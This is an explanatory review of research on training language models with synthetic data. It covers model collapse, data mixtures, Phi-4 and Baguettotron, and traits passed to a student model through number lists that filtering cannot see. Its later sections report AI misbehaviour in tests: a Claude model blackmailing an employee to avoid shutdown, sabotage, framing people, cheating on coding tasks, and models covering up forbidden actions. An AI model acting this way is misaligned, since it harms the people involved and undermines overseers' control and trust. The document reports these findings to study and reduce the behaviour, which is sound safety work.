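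After ten rounds, the error is 10 units with replacement and at most 1.55 with accumulation. With the control's dataset, which grows but is fully synthetic, round $i$ adds $1/i$ units, so the error reaches about 2.9 units after ten rounds and keeps growing without limit.

The evidence for accumulation is good, but the experiment on stories used TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, so its "real" data contained no human writing and probably few of the rare cases that collapse would remove. The team's experiment with photographs of faces is more informative about rare cases. Accumulating data preserved the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but the models no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories, and error rose slowly. Average error can therefore stay bounded while models lose detail.

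*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse persists in any mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This result and that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because they use different definitions of collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* tests whether a mixture does worse than the same amount of purely real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues test whether error grows without limit over many generations. An error that settles at 1.64 units instead of 1 counts as collapse under the first definition but not under the second. *Position* (2025), a paper on the term's various meanings, points out that the real share of the data also falls towards zero under accumulation, so a lasting minimum share of real data is sufficient to avoid collapse but not necessary.

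### Mixtures that developers might actually use

Developers more often generate text once, with a capable model, and mix it with web pages. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of such mixtures. They used a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to rewrite web pages in the style of Wikipedia, rewrite web pages as questions and answers, and invent textbooks. They measured the trained models' loss on 15 kinds of human text.

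Models trained only on rewritten pages did no better than models trained only on ordinary web pages. Models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary pages did much better than either, and with large amounts of data they reached the same loss five to ten times faster. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

Textbooks were less useful, and on their own gave clearly higher losses than web pages. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook pure web data after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds never did. For small models and datasets, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%. Kang and colleagues conclude that rewritten text showed no sign of collapse after one round, while textbooks showed some of the patterns that the theory predicts. This makes sense if rewritten text keeps much of the variety of its source pages, while the variety in a textbook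 has to come from the model that writes it.

The comparison used unfiltered web pages, and rewriting them into clean prose works partly as a quality filter, so a developer with a well-filtered corpus might gain less from rewriting. Loss is also a poor measure of how often a model invents facts or which rare facts it has lost.

*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reaches a more cautious conclusion. It tested models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on reasoning, retrieval and writing tasks. Performance stayed within 3% of the baseline with up to 20% synthetic data, but fell by 8–15% beyond 30%, with the largest drops in mathematics and code. The share that Kang and colleagues recommend is therefore at the edge of what this study found safe. However, the studies used different measures, and a model's loss on general prose could easily improve while its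 mathematics gets worse.

Findings also differ on how model size affects the results of training on synthetic text. In the 2025 task study, larger models tolerated about twice as much synthetic data as smaller ones. Kang and colleagues found that larger models benefited less from it than smaller ones, and "Strong Model Collapse" predicts that larger models suffer more when synthetic text differs a lot from real text. Nobody has published a comparison at the scale of the leading models that would settle this.

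A more capable generator does not always produce better training text. Text from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was better for training than text from one with 3 billion, but text from a version with 70 billion was no better than text from the 8-billion model and was sometimes worse.

### What Phi-4 forgot

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known assistants trained heavily on generated text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 14 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Of these, 40% were synthetic and 15% were rewritten web pages. The rest were ordinary web pages (15%), code (20%), and books, academic papers and similar sources (10%). Training went through the synthetic text almost 14 times but the ordinary web pages only about once.

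Microsoft gives two reasons for preferring generated text. Human solutions to a mathematics problem may begin with the answer, which a model can't work out in one step, while a generated solution proceeds in order. And if a fact appears only in forum posts, a model may give it a low probability of coming up in a conversation with an assistant. Rewriting the posts in an assistant's style makes the fact easier to retrieve. On this account, a model trained on the raw web has learned some facts that it seems to lack because it doesn't produce them.

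Abdin and colleagues at Microsoft trained a model with 13 billion parameters only on synthetic text. It did better than the company's earlier Phi-3 on most tests, scoring 12.1 points higher on a programming test, but it scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA's factual questions. When rewritten web pages made up half the data, the TriviaQA gap shrank to 7.7 points. Abdin and colleagues also say that models trained only on synthetic data invented more answers, but they give no figures.

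Phi-3 differed from these models in more than its web data, so a second set of experiments gives a fairer comparison. The team trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, kept a quarter of the data constant, and varied the rest. The table shows the difference in points from the mixture the team chose for Phi-4.

| Source of the other three quarters | TriviaQA | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
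| Synthetic text only | −3.0 | +3.3 | +4.0 |
| Synthetic text and rewritten pages | −3.7 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Synthetic text and web pages | +6.9 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| All three equally | +3.3 | −3.3 | −5.4 |

Replacing some synthetic text with web pages raised factual recall by almost ten points and lowered the exam and mathematics scores by four or five. Rewritten pages did not improve recall here, although they had seemed to in the larger experiment. The web's advantage on TriviaQA is consistent with synthetic lessons covering common knowledge well and obscure facts badly, but the test doesn't separate common facts from rare ones, so this is an inference.

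The finished Phi-4 scored only 3.0 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, compared with 7.6 for Phi-3 and 39.4 for GPT-4o. The synthetic data may not be to blame. Qwen 2.5, a rival with the same number of parameters, scored 5.4, and Phi-4 scored higher than that before post-training. Microsoft then trained the model to decline questions it couldn't answer, which lowers this score but reduces invented answers. The company considers this better behaviour, which seems right for a model that rarely knows the answers.

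Even after the training, Phi-4 sometimes supplied a biography when asked "Who is X?" about a plausible but made-up name. The report attributes this to the model's size. Size must matter, since GPT-4o-mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 also did better on SimpleQA. The mixture experiments suggest that the data contributed too, but they measured recall. No published experiment compares how often matched models invent biographies when trained on more or less web text.

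### A model with no web pages at all

*It's All Training*, published in 2026 by the French company Pleias and several universities, describes SYNTH, a set of almost 80 billion generated tokens based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The main model trained on it, Baguettotron, has about 600 million parameters. Every factual question in SYNTH comes with a passage from a real article, so the model generating the text doesn't have to rely on its memory, as a model writing a textbook does.

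*It's All Training* (2026) compared a model trained on SYNTH with two models of the same architecture, trained with equal compute on human-written collections, English Wikipedia and educational PDF files. SYNTH's model led by 16–17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11–14 on open-ended ones. The comparison somewhat favours SYNTH, whose text includes questions, answers and reasoning derived from a much stronger model. The other two models saw instructions only in a short second stage, and both still scored no better than guessing on MMLU. The test therefore measures the value of training on a stronger model's output as well as the value of synthetic text.

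Baguettotron's knowledge depends heavily on which articles its developers chose. It recalled facts from those articles better than comparable open models did, but lagged well behind Qwen3-0.6B on tests that favour broad knowledge of the web. The developers chose only a small fraction of English Wikipedia's roughly seven million articles, so nearly everyone with a minor entry is missing. Web filters remove such rare facts by accident, whereas Baguettotron's developers never included them.

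Baguettotron's developers also treated invented answers as a data problem. They reasoned that a model learns always to answer if every question in its corpus has a confident answer, so they made a fifth of the factual examples end in a refusal, a correction or a hedge. They attribute part of the model's factual precision to its tendency to decline questions it can't answer correctly. Phi-4's training included similar examples only in post-training. Comparing the two models can't show which approach works better, because Phi-4 has over 20 times as many parameters and was trained on different data. A matched test would take little compute at Baguettotron's size.

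### Confidence after training on its own answers

Few experiments on synthetic data measure calibration. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) did so in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its own answers and repeated this for five rounds. After each round, they tested it on 600 multiple-choice exam questions.

The original model was already badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 96.3% and an accuracy of 57.3%. Training could hardly make that worse, so the researchers first rescaled the confidence to match the accuracy and then measured how far apart training moved the two. As a rough measure of diversity, they also tracked entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

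| Trained on | Entropy kept per round | Final accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, each used twice | 80% | 56.7% | +4.9 points |
| Own answers, each used once | 94% | 56.9% | −1.7 points |
| Half own answers, half reference answers | 131% | 56.9% | −19.0 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed under any of these methods, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problems in the standard loop. There, the model became less diverse and more overconfident, and its accuracy on the fifth of questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

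Self-training doesn't have to cause this. If a model with probabilities $p_\theta(y)$ trains on exact samples of its own output, the average update is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. This is the same reason that the rare event's average frequency stayed constant, and in both cases chance can still move a single run.

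The standard loop broke the rule in two ways. It trained the model on each answer twice, which pulled the model towards that answer. It also used a common setting that drops the least likely tokens, so the model always chose any token with a probability of 95% or more. That applied to 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds. When the researchers removed both features, entropy stayed flat, though they ran that test only once.

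Real answers prevented the loss of diversity but left the model seriously underconfident. Most of the error was a uniform shift, so rescaling the confidence, without any labelled answers, reduced the half-and-half model's calibration error from 0.192 to 0.074. Rescaling can't repair the mistakes among the highest-confidence answers, because it leaves their ranking mostly unchanged.

These results come from fine-tuning one small model on short answers. They suggest that synthetic data can make a model overconfident or underconfident, and that how the text is sampled and repeated may matter as much as whether a person or a model wrote it. No comparable results exist for a model like Phi-4 or Baguettotron.

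Most evidence on diversity comes from the generated text, not from the models trained on it. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) scored human responses at 89.2 for variety of wording and generated ones at 79.6, but their scores for variety of meaning were much closer (0.971 and 0.951). As the collection grew, vocabulary also increased much faster in human text. Kang and colleagues found that their synthetic text covered a slightly narrower range of words than web pages. Yet the web pages, which had the widest range and the closest match to the test text, did not produce the best models. Slightly less varied text can be worth accepting if it is cleaner, at least when models are judged by average loss.

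### Traits that pass through number lists

Generated text can also carry something of its writer that no reader would notice. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the design:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model an instruction such as "You love cats" and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
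2. They discard any reply that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on about 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal, despite training only on numbers. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, this mostly required the teacher and student to start from the same model, or from very closely matched ones.

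A simplified version of their theory shows why a shared start matters. Let the teacher's parameters be $\theta_0 + \epsilon\Delta$, where $\theta_0$ is the shared starting point and $\epsilon\Delta$ is the small change that produced the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $\epsilon J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to the parameters. One small training step to close that gap moves the student by $\eta\epsilon J^{\top}\!J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

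$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta\epsilon J^{\top}\!J\Delta\right) = \eta\epsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

Imitating the teacher on any subject, even lists of numbers, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's or leaves them unchanged. A student with a different starting point has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Later experiments found that the effect was fragile in some ways and more general in others. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of all the parameters. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) was the same as in training, but in only 12.9%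 when there was no system prompt. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect while training all the parameters of a much smaller model, so LoRA isn't always necessary. Preferences also seem to transfer between unrelated models, though the effect is usually tiny. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every control, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, typically by less than one point.

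The researchers also found that number frequencies explain part of the effect. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, and these passed on 40–92% of the preference in one family of models, but only 5–36% in another. A teacher that prefers bears apparently produces certain numbers slightly more often, and a related student has the same association between those numbers and bears. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers had destroyed the effect in earlier work with other models, so frequencies can't be the whole explanation.

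A trait can also survive several rounds of training on model output. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, then trained a chain of ten students, each on number lists written by the model before it. The owl-trained model mentioned owls in every answer, the first student in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The original Qwen model never mentioned them. The team picked two of its three starting models because more of their output passed the filter, so other chains might fade faster. Rare facts can vanish in a single generation, but this preference, which the owl-trained model expressed every time, faded gradually.

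The main risk when building a training set is using a model with an unwanted trait to write data for a closely related model. Reading the text or filtering it for the trait would not reveal the problem. Using a generator from an unrelated family should greatly reduce the risk, although some experiments have passed preferences between families through ordinary prose, which can carry more than numbers can. It is sensible to test the finished model for the trait, but with more than one kind of prompt. Without the usual system prompt, Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation student models never mentioned owls, yet their internal activity still showed a shift towards the teacher model that preferred owls.

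## Removing or adding text about how AI systems behave

A model can pick up another model's preference from lists of numbers in which a reader would not notice it. Text that openly describes AI systems may also affect how a model behaves. The web contains many stories, news articles and research papers in which AI systems lie, seize power or resist shutdown. Some researchers worry that a model trained on this text learns to expect such behaviour from an AI, and then behaves that way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this self-fulfilling misalignment in a 2025 essay, where misalignment means that a system acts against its developers' or users' intentions.

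If a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant" and then describes a plan to shut the assistant down, the most likely continuation depends partly on what AI systems do in similar passages of the training data. Plain statements about AI systems may have the same effect as stories. A model trained on statements that a certain assistant always answers in German may answer in German when a prompt gives it that assistant's name.

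Turner still considered the idea "pretty hypothetical" when interviewed for Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

### Filtering AI out of the web, or adding to it

*Alignment Pretraining* tested the hypothesis with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Researchers led by Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, trained the models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data.

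The researchers used two keyword rules to filter out text about AI. The first removed any document with a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "RLHF" (a training method for assistants). The second removed any document that had both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a word from several lists of mostly negative terms, such as "kills" or "manipulates". One of those terms was "goals", so the rule could remove a report on a robot football match. The filter also removed a podcast transcript in which the host advertised a networking course and a guest predicted endless war between humans and any equally intelligent species. Because the researchers prioritised recall over precision, the filter also removed a lot of neutral and favourable text about AI.

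Two other models were trained on the unfiltered data plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One set of documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other showed them behaving well in similar situations. Language models wrote both sets in forms such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. A further model was trained on the filtered data plus the documents showing good behaviour.

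A Claude model wrote the test's 4,174 questions from texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the AI's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action, averaged over several prompt formats and both orders of the options.

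Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the invented documents covered the situations in them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and no documents covered them. The table gives misalignment rates before and after identical post-training, measured with prompts that told the model it was an AI.

| Training data | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
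|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| Text about AI removed, good examples added | 4.2% | 4.0% | 10.6% | 8.8% |

Before post-training, removing text about AI lowered the rate on the article questions by about 14 points, and adding good examples lowered it by about 36. Filtering helped only a little more once the good examples were added. After post-training, the benefit of filtering depended on the prompt. When the prompt didn't say that the model was an AI, the filtered model with good examples did slightly worse than its unfiltered counterpart (15.6% against 13.2%).

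The article questions overstate the benefit of the good examples, because about 2,800 documents per question showed an AI making the right choice. The textbook questions are a fairer test, and the improvement on them was nearly as large. But they have the same format as the article questions and cover many of the same topics, such as deception and power-seeking, so they don't show how the model would behave in an ordinary conversation or a long task.

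Answering at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model was closer to having no preference than to preferring bad behaviour. A more capable model might do better without any special documents. OLMo 3, a model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 13.6% on the article questions. Its post-training was much the same, with additional reinforcement learning, but the two models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the difference in scores.

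### Bad examples and timing

The bad examples give only mixed support to the hypothesis. They raised the rate by six points on the article questions and hardly at all on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the unfiltered model. The researchers suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to correct, much as 4chan posts made models easier to detoxify.

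The result was very different when the bad examples came only in an extra final stage, about 1% of the whole run. The rate on the article questions was then 73.5% before post-training and 47.5% after it, compared with 41.0% for the unfiltered model. This is the study's clearest evidence that text about bad AI can make a model worse. The amount of such text in a corpus may also matter less than where it comes in training. The researchers have no full explanation, and they trained each model only once.

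Good examples also worked well late in training. Adding them only in the final stage, with about a tenth as many tokens, gave a rate of 0.9% before post-training and 14.4% after it. A developer could therefore try this on an existing model with little extra training. Minder, Jiao and colleagues found a clearer advantage in starting early. They trained smaller models on text describing a well-behaved AI character, and the models made better choices in moral dilemmas when this text was present from the beginning than when it came only at the end.

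The benefits of good examples survived further fine-tuning on code and multiple-choice questions. But after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all the models gave misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, whatever their pretraining data.

### Why absence may be a weak teacher

A filter removes one influence on a model's behaviour without choosing what takes its place. Suppose that a model told it is an AI draws half of its behaviour from text about AI, where 60% of choices are bad, and half from text about people, where 30% are bad. Its misalignment rate is

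$$0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 30\% = 45\%.$$

Removing all the text about AI leaves the 30% that comes from text about people, who also lie to keep their jobs or gain power. No filter for text about AI can bring the rate below that. But if a developer keeps everything and adds good examples until they determine four fifths of the model's behaviour, with 1% bad choices among them, the rate falls to

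$$0.2 \times 45\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 9.8\%.$$

These shares are only an illustration, and nobody has measured the actual ones. With shares like these, filtering could have a real effect and still achieve much less than adding examples.

*Alignment Pretraining* offers a related explanation. The filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about how an AI should act when the stakes are high. Many of the examples of good behaviour describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it, so a model trained on them learns about both the temptation and the right response.

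Personality tests partly support this. The researchers told each model that it was an AI and asked, for example, whether it was acceptable to destroy somebody's business in revenge. Before post-training, the filtered model's answers were closer to random than the unfiltered model's, and it scored higher on traits such as psychopathy. It seems to have learned little about how an AI should respond. That can't fully explain its results, though, because random answers would have scored about 50% on the main test and the filtered model scored 31%. It must have learned something about the right choice from text unrelated to AI.

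A filter also can't remove ideas that a model could work out for itself. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any AI clever enough to be dangerous could see without help that resources are useful and that it can't finish a task once it has been shut down. This is persuasive for very capable systems, but it doesn't rule out that filtering could affect how current models behave.

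### The cost to other abilities

Filtering out text about AI had almost no measured effect on general ability. Across seven benchmarks, the post-trained models averaged 49% with unfiltered data and 48% with filtered data. Adding good examples throughout training lowered the average to 45%, and adding them late lowered it to 47%.

The larger drop came mostly from two tests. Accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on everyday physical reasoning. Yet when the researchers added the same examples to the filtered data, the model scored 84% and 66% on those tests and lost 11 points in mathematics instead. It is hard to see why the documents would harm physical reasoning in one model and mathematics in the other. Much of the variation is probably chance, and researchers would need repeated runs to measure the size of the loss.

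### A larger model and more realistic tests

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers tried the documents from this study on a stronger model, a pretrained one about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and left a third as it was. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

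On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than before. The differences mostly disappeared on tests that were less like the documents, such as real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception and coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. In the tests where the models acted as agents, they did not differ significantly on average.

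In the chat tests, models trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as those trained on neither, and on one test the bad examples led to better behaviour than the good ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make AI misbehaviour more salient to the model, so that later training improves its behaviour faster. This is a guess, but it fits Geodesic's finding that the model trained on bad examples had a lower misalignment rate after post-training.

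The experiment is good evidence that success on the multiple-choice test doesn't carry over reliably to realistic situations. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of text, because it used only invented scenarios, totalling about 340 million tokens. It also didn't include a model trained without text about AI, so it can't show whether filtering would have done better.

### Teaching Claude the reasons

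Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct a fault in Claude 4. The model sometimes resorted to blackmail in one fictional test, where it read a company's emails and learned that an employee who was about to shut it down was having an affair.

The team concluded that its safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, had not covered situations in which the model acts on its own, so the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character. The team thinks the model's expectations about how an AI behaves came largely from science fiction, but did not test this by removing science fiction from the training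 data.

It instead added documents discussing Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and stories about AI systems that behaved well. In many of the stories, the AI handled difficult conversations calmly and the narrator described its reasoning. Few if any of the added texts resembled the test, but together they cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, models trained on constitution documents kept their advantage through reinforcement learning aimed at making them harmless.

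The team also compared kinds of post-training data, measuring the average misbehaviour rate on three tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, did at least as well. Claude had rewritten each answer in that set to fit the constitution, and without this last step the rate was 19%. Claude wrote both versions, so hidden traits passed on through generated text are unlikely to explain the difference.

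These results support the case for adding good text, but the comparison with filtering still depends on Geodesic's experiment. Kutasov and colleagues are also unsure what made the stories work, and any stories about kind AI systems might have been enough. Geodesic tried something similar by adding an AI companion to classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, but this did much worse than its targeted documents. However, its models were small, and most of the text in those novels was about other characters and the plot.

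Examples of good behaviour reduced blackmail by models at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the two companies' results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Anthropic used documents that explained a set of principles, followed by safety training that could build on those principles. OpenAI used documents that described single choices, and its later training rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics. Testing each set of documents with each kind of later training would show which difference matters.

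### Anthropic's warning in December

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, is less hopeful. Jack Lindsey, who studies models' internal workings at Anthropic, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

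The two statements are compatible. In the experiments from May, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generalised poorly. It had trained on situations like the blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, which suggests that it had not fully adopted the character it had learned about.

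Still, Anthropic says it has used the newer methods in every production model since Opus 4.5. If training on the constitution and good stories had solved the problem in general, Lindsey would have had less reason to write this in the December post. The post sets out a team's priorities and doesn't compare training methods, so it is weak evidence against any particular method. But it is a good reason not to treat a fall in the blackmail rate as a measure of a model's character.

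### What a model might lose by never reading about AI failures

*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* suggested leaving out research on machine learning and AI safety so that a model would know less about its own workings and about methods for catching misbehaviour. The aim was to limit what the model could do, whereas self-fulfilling misalignment concerns how a model is inclined to behave. The paper predicted large safety gains with almost no loss of general ability.

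The general benchmarks from Geodesic's experiment fit that expectation, but they do not measure how well a model recognises AI failures. A model that has never read about such failures might not notice that another model is cheating on a test or hiding a mistake, which matters because developers increasingly use models to monitor other models. It might also be a poor assistant for safety research, or give users bad advice about how far to trust an AI system. Such a loss is plausible because models trained on less abusive text became worse at recognising abuse.

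No published experiment seems to have tested whether models trained without text about how AI systems behave are worse at identifying or explaining misbehaviour by others. *Alignment Pretraining* tested what models would do themselves. MMLU includes questions on machine learning, but the study gives only the overall score, which was 53% with and without the filter.

The missing test would be fairly easy to run because Geodesic has released its models. Researchers could give the filtered and unfiltered versions records of AI agents at work, some honest and some deceptive, and measure how well each version tells them apart. They could then fine-tune both on the same labelled examples to see whether the filtered model catches up. A separate set of closed-book questions about known AI failures would measure the loss of knowledge.

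If the loss turned out to be large, a developer might have an alternative to keeping or removing the text. Anthropic has studied a way to confine sensitive knowledge to parts of a model that the developer can switch on or off. In principle, a company could switch on the part containing knowledge of AI failures for monitoring and safety research and leave it off elsewhere. It would first have to show that doing so changes the model's knowledge without changing its behaviour.
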